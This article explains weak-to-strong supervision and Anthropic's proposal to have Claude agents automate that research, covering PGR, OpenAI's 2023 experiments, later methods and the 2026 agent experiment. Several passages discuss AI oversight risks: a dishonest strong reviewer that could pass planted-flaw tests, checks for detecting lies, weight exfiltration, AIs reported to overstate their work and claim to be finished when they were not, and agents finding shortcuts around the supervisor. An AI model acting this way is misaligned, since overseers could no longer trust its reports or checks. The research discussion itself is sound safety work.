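# Automated weak-to-strong research: using weaker, trusted models to supervise research that is hard to evaluate

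## Why some research is hard to evaluate, and how weak supervision might help automate it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers now delegate parts of their work to AI agents, which are language models that write code, run experiments and act on the results over many steps with little human input. These agents do best when a computer can score their output, but much alignment research cannot be scored this way. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have proposed a workaround that builds on earlier work at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Agents would first look for better methods of "weak-to-strong" training, in which a less capable model is the only teacher available for a more capable one. Results on this problem can be scored. If the agents found good methods, developers would use those methods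 to train models for research that people can judge only imperfectly.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike suggested in 2024 that tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms. A crisp task has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Raising a model's score on a fixed benchmark is crisp because researchers can run the benchmark before and after a change and compare the scores. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls such problems "outcome-gradable".

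A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Choosing which project to pursue next is an example. Two experienced researchers can rank the same three proposals differently, and the results do little to show who was right, because the team only learns how the project it picked turned out.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses without trouble, and a developer can safely train a model on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for cases where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as judging whether an experiment shows that a model is safe. Suppose a model behaves well in a thousand test conversations. Whether that predicts good behaviour in real use depends on whether the tests covered the right situations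 and whether the model could tell it was being tested. Reviewers who share a mistaken assumption about these points will all pass the same bad experiment, so adding reviewers does not help much. Similarly, 19th-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually forced them to drop the idea.

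The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a whole body of research as a hard-to-supervise task, so choosing a project can go from fuzzy to hard to supervise as more depends on the choice. Work that looks crisp also involves judgement calls. For example, an agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the write-up.

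Hard-to-evaluate research is more common in alignment than in ordinary AI research. Someone trying to make a model better at mathematics can test it after each change to its training. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would take harmful actions against its developers' wishes once deployed, but cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much it proves.

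Leike had made a rougher distinction in July 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He separated ordinary machine-learning engineering (implementing experiments, running them, looking at the results) from deciding what to try and where a line of research should go next. He expected the field at large to automate the engineering, and thought alignment researchers would have to work out how to automate the rest.

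Leike has since come to see the fuzzy part as less of an obstacle. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay he wrote at Anthropic after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he conceded that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of that year. But he pointed out that several areas of alignment research already have usable measures, and that decisions of taste take up a very small share of researchers' time. That small share understates how much these decisions matter, because a decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether researchers learn anything from six months of engineering. And if Bowkis and colleagues are right about the judgement calls inside crisp work, decisions of taste can't be cleanly separated from the engineering.

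### Weak supervisors, strong students and the gap between them

Developers mostly steer today's language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This relies on raters who can tell good outputs from bad. OpenAI's announcement *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes hypothetical models that write millions of lines of code too intricate even for experts to follow, and calls people "weak supervisors" relative to such models.

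In 2023 they could not study that situation directly, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the research paper behind the announcement, put a small language model in the person's place. Their set-up takes three training runs. The researchers fine-tune a small model (train it further for one task) on correct answers, which makes it the weak supervisor. They let it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a much larger model on those labels; the larger model is the strong student. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its performance serves as the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do on the task. Later work, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) for one, keeps the same three runs and the same score, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

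PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matched the supervisor would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1. A student that got 55% would score −0.25.

The PGR of 0.75 matches the student's 75% accuracy only by coincidence. In this example, a student with a perfect PGR of 1 would still get a fifth of the questions wrong. PGR is also sensitive to the size of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor scored 78% and the ceiling stayed at 80%, a student at 79.5% would also have a PGR of 0.75, after gaining only 1.5 points. A one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would then shift PGR by 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the first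 example. Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, because both the ceiling and the test depend on them. This makes it usable on benchmarks but not on fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key.

A student model can outperform the teacher whose labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a large model has already learned much of what the task requires from its initial training text, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform. Getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has is called elicitation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains the improvement by complementary knowledge. It considers how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, and suggests that each is right about things the other gets wrong, so the student can gain from the teacher's labels while keeping some of what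 it already knew.

A large model could just as well learn to reproduce its weak supervisor's answers, including the errors, because the labels reward exactly that. Theory does not show whether this will happen on a given task, and in OpenAI's 2023 experiments with weak supervisors, the gains varied considerably across kinds of task.

### The bootstrapping proposal

The goal of using AI to help with alignment research is older than weak-to-strong supervision. In March 2022, Leike published a post called "A minimal viable product for alignment" in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In software, a minimal viable product is the smallest version of a product that is already useful. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) stated the corresponding goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help people solve all the other alignment problems.

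The following summer, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to pursue this goal. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date and gave it four years to solve the alignment of systems much smarter than people. The plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at very large scale. OpenAI named two ingredients for training it on work that people struggle to evaluate. One was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work. The other was generalisation from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot, which the weak-to-strong experiments of December 2023 studied. Leike told AXRP that he expected the first automated researcher to work out how to align its next version, which would do the same for its own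 successor, rather than take on superintelligence straight away.

In these plans, human researchers would develop weak-to-strong training and then use it on the automated researcher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) proposes that the agents also develop the training method.

1. Pose weak-to-strong supervision as a crisp problem, with PGR as the score. Burns and colleagues had already done most of this, and Wen and colleagues built a version that agents can work in.
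2. Let agents search for methods that raise the score. This is what happened in Anthropic's experiment in automating weak-to-strong research, where the agents beat the human baseline by a wide margin.
3. Check that the methods work in domains other than the one the agents optimised for. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale, with mixed results.
4. Use the methods to train models on fuzzy research skills. Anthropic's example is the scoping of research projects. In April 2026 the company described this step as something it could do, and reported no attempt at it.
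5. Use the improved models to carry out and judge further research, including research on how to train their successors. This depends on the fourth step, and Anthropic reported no trial of it either.

The available evidence for the first three steps comes from the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, reporting on their own work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) applied automated research to ten further alignment problems, but public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure these too. It cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

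Anthropic's two April texts differ a little in how much they claim. Wen and colleagues write that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make bootstrapping possible on problems whose outcomes can't be graded. In its own summary, the company writes more cautiously that if agents found much better methods, and if those methods generalised across domains, developers could use them to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work. The cautious wording is better because the claim depends almost entirely on whether the methods generalise.

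The reason is that researchers need correct answers to compute PGR. On the first three steps, they hold these answers back and use them to grade each method. At the fourth step they have no correct answers, so they can't compute the ceiling or the student's accuracy and have to rely on the method's results on other tasks. But a method that closes most of the gap on chat, mathematics and code may not do so on scoping projects.

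Some partial checks are possible. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having a layperson supervise tasks that are hard for laypeople to judge but easy for experts, with an expert's verdict as the answer key. They also suggest using finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. A developer could ask the model which of several such projects would succeed, then look up what happened. Developers would learn a good deal about the fourth step from these checks, but only for questions that someone has already answered.

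The form of the tasks is less of a problem. The published weak-to-strong experiments rely heavily on yes-or-no questions or choices between two options, and a developer can put many research judgements in that form, such as whether an experiment is sound or which of two proposals is better. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike similarly narrowed his problem to binary classification of somewhat ambiguous tasks without access to the true answer.

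### The agents, the models they study and the people

The words "weak" and "strong" are confusing here because an experiment like Anthropic's includes weak and strong models, but other models do the research.

The researchers in that experiment were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading commercial model at the time. They experimented on models from Qwen, a family whose weights anyone can download. The weak supervisor had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong student about four billion, so the student was strong only relative to its supervisor. Both were much less capable than Claude, and Anthropic's researchers picked small models partly because experiments on them run quickly. The weak Qwen model supervised the strong one, not the Claude agents. The agents sent their students' predictions to a server that held the correct answers, and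 the server returned a PGR.

The weak labels all came from a weak model standing in for people, just as the strong model stood in for a future system more capable than its human overseers. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, from December 2023, Leike wrote that he eventually wanted to replace the small models with human supervision. Small models are convenient because they label thousands of examples quickly and researchers can choose how weak they are. But Burns and colleagues warned that using them may make the problem look easier than it is. A future model will have learned a great deal about how people think and err, so it could imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than the strong models of 2023 imitated a small model's mistakes.

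In the fourth step of the proposal, Claude switches from being the researcher to being the strong student, and the training is meant to bring out its skill at scoping projects. Anthropic does not specify who would supply the labels. They could come from people or from a less capable model that the developers have decided to trust.

### Trusting a weaker model

In this literature, a "trusted" model is one that its developers are willing to rely on as an overseer, whether or not they have good reasons to. They usually trust it because it is less capable than the model it oversees or because they have tested it more thoroughly.

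One reason to trust a weaker model more is that sustained deception takes skill. Leike's December 2023 post describes consistency checks such as asking the same question in different ways, comparing a model's answer on a whole problem with its answers on the parts, and comparing its claims with what researchers can find out about its internal workings. Each additional check raises the level of ability a model would need to lie undetected, so a weaker model is more likely to fall below that level, and passing the checks is stronger evidence of its honesty than it would be for a more capable model. Leike made a related point to AXRP about skills that developers can measure directly, such as telling coherent lies or getting past security to copy the model's own weights out of the company's systems. A model that is poor at these things has fewer ways to do harm, even if something has gone wrong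 in its training.

Weaker models are also easier to test. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models below human level, where mistakes do little harm and misbehaviour is often easy to catch because current models frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning. An overseer or research assistant also does not have to compete for customers. Leike argued in the same AXRP interview that an automated alignment researcher could be less capable than the best system available, because the only realistic alternative is hiring more people.

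None of this shows that a weak model is dependable at a particular job. A model too limited to carry out an elaborate plot can still give a careless or flattering review. Ryan Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that AI systems oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

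A weaker supervisor misses more, and its errors are concentrated in the hard cases, where a reviewer is most needed. Weak-to-strong training makes up for only part of this. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that when the supervisor's performance was close to the student's ceiling of 0.74, the basic method closed a large share of the gap between them (a high PGR). That share fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker and the gap widened.

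Suppose a hundred research plans each contain a serious flaw. A trusted weak reviewer catches 60 of them. A stronger reviewer would catch 90 if it did the job honestly and, in the worst case, none if it did not. The stronger reviewer would catch more flaws on average if the chance of its being honest were above two in three, because 90 times two-thirds is 60. But the average leaves out how each reviewer fails. The weak reviewer lets through 40 flawed plans, and people can estimate that rate in advance by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. A dishonest strong reviewer could let all 100 through, and it might well pass the same test if it could tell which flaws were planted. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that it is honest, either.

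Weak-to-strong training is partly an attempt to avoid this tradeoff. The labels come from a supervisor the developers trust, the competence comes from the strong student, and if the training works, the resulting model is both trustworthy and competent. PGR measures how much of the strong model's competence the training recovers, but not whether the model can be trusted. A student can score close to 1 on every task with an answer key and still behave differently on tasks without one. Leike described this risk in 2023. He wrote that using the method where nobody can check the answers was a "leap of faith", and that developers should expect a highly capable model to understand when they were taking it. He was reluctant to take that leap and suggested using weak-to-strong training as one check among several. For example, developers could train a model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it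 with a separate model that had learned from human labels through weak-to-strong training.

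## OpenAI's 2023 experiments with weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues introduced the method in experiments published in December 2023. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Training the largest model took roughly ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest, so the team could pair supervisors with students that were slightly or far more capable.

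For each task, OpenAI trained the weak supervisor on the correct answers to half of the training examples, then used it to label the other half for the strong student. The tasks came from three settings. The first was 22 public language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets, all converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model was given the moves of a game so far and had to produce the best next move. The third was reward modelling, using OpenAI's own comparison data from ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

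The researchers repeatedly checked the students' answers against the correct ones while developing their methods, which could have led them to favour methods that happened to suit those tests. To guard against this, they left GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

### Recovery in the three settings

Student models nearly always outperformed their weaker supervisors, even when they were simply fine-tuned on the supervisors' labels, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the setting.

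On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. It rose as the student grew, which is encouraging for a method meant for students far more capable than their supervisors. On chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR for any given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students with much weaker supervisors even solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning on the weak labels than before.

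Reward modelling gave the poorest results. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when supervisor and student were fairly close. This result matters more than the other two for automating research, because judging which of two research proposals is better is much more like reward modelling than like solving a chess puzzle with one best move. A reward model has to compare open-ended pieces of writing, and its judgments can only be checked against what people preferred.

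As a partial remedy, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and replies before the weak-label training, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when they also stopped training at the point where the student was most accurate, which they could determine only by checking the correct answers. The extra text may also have given the student an unfair advantage, since people or stronger models had written some of the replies.

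These figures also don't measure how well the reward model would work for training an assistant, because the OpenAI team tested only its accuracy on comparisons and left the reinforcement learning step to future work. Reinforcement learning rewards an assistant for any reply that the reward model scores highly, including replies it overrates, and training tends to produce such replies. A reward model can therefore be accurate on a fixed set of comparisons and still be a poor training signal.

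### Why students correct some errors and copy others

The researchers thought the gains came from weak labels eliciting what the student already knew. To test this, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) without changing the model. On a subset of the language datasets, a probe trained on correct answers was right 72% of the time, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct answers, the probe reached 78%. The flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. This probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, so the activations contained information about the right answers that the student's output didn't reflect.

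A more recent theoretical paper, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), studies elicitation in reward modelling using small two-layer networks. It assumes that the strong model already has some knowledge of the tasks from its initial training. Its analysis may help explain how elicitation works, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular model has that knowledge.

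Students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. In plain fine-tuning, the student often agreed with its supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to PGR on the language tasks, but this too requires the answer key.

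Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to imitate. One possible reason is that a small model's mistakes are hard for another model to predict. To test how much predictability matters, Burns and colleagues compared two artificial supervisors on a set of science questions. One could use only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The other gave the correct answers, with enough flipped at random to match the first supervisor's accuracy. Students barely improved on the first supervisor but far outperformed the second.

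Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas consistent errors form a pattern that the student can learn along with the task. This is a problem for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human errors are systematic by definition. For example, reviewers who all overrate experiments with large sample sizes would teach the student to overrate them too.

### The confidence loss and intermediate models

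To discourage copying, the team added an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and here it has two parts:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

For a yes-or-no question x, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from its target. f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer, which is 1 (yes) if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 (no) otherwise. The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. It rises from zero over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

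Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.30 and the student assigns it 0.80, which is above the threshold. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.30. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training moves the student's probability slightly further from the supervisor's.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, which makes sense because making a student more confident in its own predictions only helps if they are more accurate than the supervisor's.

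The researchers set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as "yes", which suited datasets they had balanced to contain equal numbers of each answer. This made little difference for most datasets but helped significantly for a few. But a developer training a model to judge whether experiments are sound would not know what share are sound, and would have to estimate it from the weak labels.

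The team's other approach, which they called bootstrapping, was to bridge a large gap between supervisor and student in several small steps. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a still larger one, and so on. Leike's hope that each automated researcher could align its successor relies on the same idea. On chess, the team used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 fresh puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students. Chess suited this method because plain training there worked well across small gaps and badly across large ones. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

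### Differences from supervising a more capable AI

Burns and colleagues identified two main ways in which their experiments might be easier than the real problem. The first is that a future model may find human mistakes easy to imitate. The team tested an extreme version of this by adding the weak supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The test exaggerates the problem, because a real model would have to infer the human answer rather than read it in the question, but it shows that the best method of 2023 depended on imitation being difficult.

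The other difference is that the strong models had probably already seen human-level answers to many of the test tasks, because their training text was full of people answering science questions, discussing ethics and reviewing products. No such text exists for superhuman abilities. A future model might acquire those abilities through reinforcement learning, for example, and they might be harder to elicit.

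The team ran a small test of this second concern using image recognition. The students were vision models trained on unlabelled images, and they had never seen the category names. AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, supplied the labels. It was right 56.6% of the time, and the best student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Elicitation can therefore work without labelled examples in the initial training, though the categories were still ordinary objects that people recognise easily.

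### Methods since 2023

People have since designed many other weak-to-strong methods, and Anthropic has had AI agents search for more. A recent group of methods, according to *Allspark* (2026), transfers what a weak model has learned during training instead of having the student copy its answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, give a clear example. They compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the student considers writing, the reward is

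r = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

so the student is rewarded for choices that training made more likely in the small model. The small model solved 51.3% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, after its training. A larger student began at 56.7%. Imitating the small model dragged the student down to about 50%, while learning from the change raised it to 63.1%. The main purpose is to save computing power. A program still has to check the small model's answers, so the method does not remove the need for an answer key.

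Reward modelling remains difficult. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others of the same general kind, such as a different company's data on helpfulness. One student, with plain training, beat its weak teacher by 1.48 percentage points on data like its training data but by only 0.52 points on another dataset about harmlessness. In another case, training with the confidence loss gave a PGR of about 15 on familiar data, but the resulting reward model was less useful than its teacher on a different dataset. A PGR that high arises only when the weak teacher and the ceiling perform almost equally well, so it is a poor measure of how good the model is.

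Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels replaces some of the student's general knowledge with quirks of one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the student's internal activations drift too far from those of the original model. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods. But one student trained with ANCHOR on the HelpSteer3 dataset scored 2.61 points lower than its weak teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

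### Trust functions

Another approach is to discard the weak labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies a more elaborate selection method to noisy labels for biological reasoning.

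Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look inside the weak teacher instead of relying on its stated confidence. A trust function is a small neural network that reads the teacher's activations at the end of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The procedure works as follows:

1. The teacher answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the trust function learns to predict from the activations which answers are right.
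2. The teacher answers new questions for which the method has no answer key, and the trust function scores each answer.
3. The strong student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

The researchers tried this on general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, competition mathematics and chess. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly for six of their pairings. "Unfiltered labels" means the same number of the teacher's labels, chosen without regard to whether they were likely to be right.

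| Task and student | Weak teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trust-filtered labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
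| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering made a large difference for OLMo2-13B on knowledge questions and for Llama on mathematics, where unfiltered labels left the student worse than before. The two Qwen students got most of their gain on knowledge and mathematics from the unfiltered labels. The Llama result matters because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained on spurious rewards.

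Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe their results as "near-lossless", but they measure recovery from the student's own starting score, whereas PGR measures it from the weak teacher's score. Their measure is stricter in that it gives no credit for what the student could do before training. Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% on the knowledge questions before any training, which would already be a PGR of about 0.78.

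The Qwen chess student did better with filtered weak labels than with correct answers, mostly because of which puzzles the trust function selected. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, but a student trained on a random selection with the same mix of difficulty scored only 35.9%, so easiness alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers also repeated the bootstrapping idea, using each filtered student as the next teacher, and Qwen3-14B reached 48.2%. All the chess puzzles came from the same source, so these tests don't show whether the gains would hold on different data.

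The researchers did test changes of data for the general-knowledge questions. They used AUC to measure how well the trust function separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

- Trained and tested on the same benchmark, the trust function had an average AUC of 0.82.
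- Trained on one large multiple-choice benchmark and tested on five others, it averaged 0.92. The researchers attribute the improvement to the much larger training set.
- Trained on chess and tested on multiple-choice questions, it fell to 0.56.

The average AUC of 0.92 covers a wide range. With the smallest Qwen model as teacher, AUC was 1.00 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but 0.76 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. SocialIQA is the closest of the five datasets to a fuzzy task.

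The method also needed more correct answers than the procedure suggests. In the knowledge experiments, the researchers used the correct answers to the new questions to decide how many labels to keep, though not which ones. They propose using a small labelled sample of the new questions to set the cutoff instead. For the fuzzy research skills in Anthropic's proposal, a developer would need such a sample and a larger set of similar judgements already known to be right or wrong. The chess result suggests that a trust function trained on a very different kind of task would be a poor substitute for one trained on similar judgements.

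## Anthropic's experiment in automating weak-to-strong research

People designed all of the training methods described so far, but in an April 2026 experiment, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better ones. On one kind of data, the agents found a method with a PGR close to 1. Anthropic's researchers ran the experiment, chose the comparisons and produced all the figures.

### How the agents worked

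Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents ran in parallel. Each had a sandbox (an isolated workspace for writing code and training models), ready-made training functions, and the code for several earlier weak-to-strong methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. The researchers gave each agent a short starting direction and let it decide what to try and how to test it.

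The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger base model from a later generation. Wen and colleagues wanted a wide gap between the two, but they also needed a supervisor that did better than guessing and a student small enough to fine-tune in under two hours.

They prepared three tasks, each with only two possible answers.

| Task | Question | Training data and familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
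|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics verification | Is this solution correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Code verification | Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

The researchers tried to remove shortcuts from the data. For example, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty in the coding task, so that a student could not do well just by noticing how hard a problem was. The agents still found ways to answer the mathematics and coding questions without using the weak supervisor. The team therefore had the agents search only on chat preference, and kept the other two tasks to test whether the resulting methods also worked on them.

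Chat preference is the reward-modelling problem from OpenAI's 2023 experiments, where PGR was usually about 0.1. It is the closest of the three to a fuzzy task.

The correct answers stayed on the remote scoring server, to which the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

### The headline result and the human baseline

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data. The first trained the student on the weak labels, and the second used only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. The third drew out the student's own judgements without labels, and the fourth used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23 on familiar and unfamiliar test data combined. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and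 cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had more time and more freedom than the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight hours a day (Anthropic's accounts don't give their hours), they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also only tuned four methods that other people had published, while the agents could invent their own. The figure of 0.23 therefore reflects careful tuning of existing methods, and nobody measured what two researchers could have invented in a week.

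The agents could also build on the human work, since they had the code for the baseline methods. Anthropic describes the agents' five days as "further" days, and its progress chart starts at the human baseline.

The agents also had the advantage of being able to score their methods as often as they liked. An agent learns a little about the test data from each PGR, so a method's score can rise partly because the method suits those particular examples. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. They don't say how often the two human researchers checked their scores. The 0.97 is also the best result from a very large number of attempts, so luck probably contributed to it.

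This matters little to a developer deciding whether to spend $18,000 on agents, who mostly cares whether the agents find a good method, not how many hours it takes. It matters more for Wen and colleagues' broader claim that the agents "outperform human researchers". Testing that claim would require a comparison with people who were also trying to invent methods, with similar computing power and equal access to the scoring service.

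However, most of the baseline methods stayed at a PGR of around 0.2 across the three tasks, which suggests that another few weeks of tuning would not have brought them close to the agents' 0.97. The agents did find something that the existing methods lacked, at least on this dataset.

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) reused the released environment at Meta as one of 13 research tasks, to produce transcripts of agents at work that other models would check for cheating. Their version has a placeholder scorer that does not compute PGR, so it cannot test the April result. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar approach to ten other alignment problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but two of the three had also worked on the April experiment.

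Wen and colleagues ran only one team with assigned starting directions and one without, so their results can't show how much the final PGR would vary from one team to the next. Repeating the search would show this, and would be fairly cheap by the standards of AI research. A repeat would need careful set-up, because SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the code repository, warns that the simplest way of running the code on a local machine may leave the correct answers accessible to the agents.

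### Two of the methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, so the 0.97 method is not among them. All five address the problem that some of the weak labels are wrong and the student has no direct way to identify which.

The EM posterior method (PGR 0.78) treats each weak label as a piece of evidence that may be mistaken. It works as follows:

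1. Before any fine-tuning, ask the strong model which of the two replies is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in both orders, then average the results. This gives a first estimate of the probability that each reply is the better one.
2. Estimate how often the weak supervisor errs on examples of this kind. The estimate takes into account how confident the supervisor was, which reply the strong model favoured, how much the strong model's answer changed with the wording, and whether the two models agreed. There are no correct answers to check against, so the method chooses the error rates that best explain the labels the supervisor actually gave.
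3. Combine the strong model's estimate with the supervisor's label, using Bayes' rule. The result, called the posterior, is an updated probability that each reply is better.
4. Fine-tune the student on these probabilities. The student should now be a better judge than the original model, so use its predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and recalculate the probabilities. The method does this twice.

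"EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical technique that alternates in this way between estimating hidden facts (here, the right answers) and quantities that depend on them (here, the supervisor's error rates).

An example with illustrative numbers shows what the third step does. Suppose the strong model gives a probability of 0.8 that reply A is better. The weak supervisor picks A in 70% of cases where A is better and in 40% of cases where it is worse. If the supervisor picks A this time, then

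P(A is better | supervisor picks A) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.56 / 0.64 = 0.875

The label has raised the probability of A a little. If the supervisor had picked B instead, the probability of A would be 0.24 / 0.36, or about 0.67. The student would still learn to favour A, though less strongly, whereas plain training would have taught it B.

If the supervisor is instead uninformative and picks A half the time whether or not A is better, the calculation becomes 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, which is the strong model's original estimate. The method therefore gives no weight to labels that carry no information.

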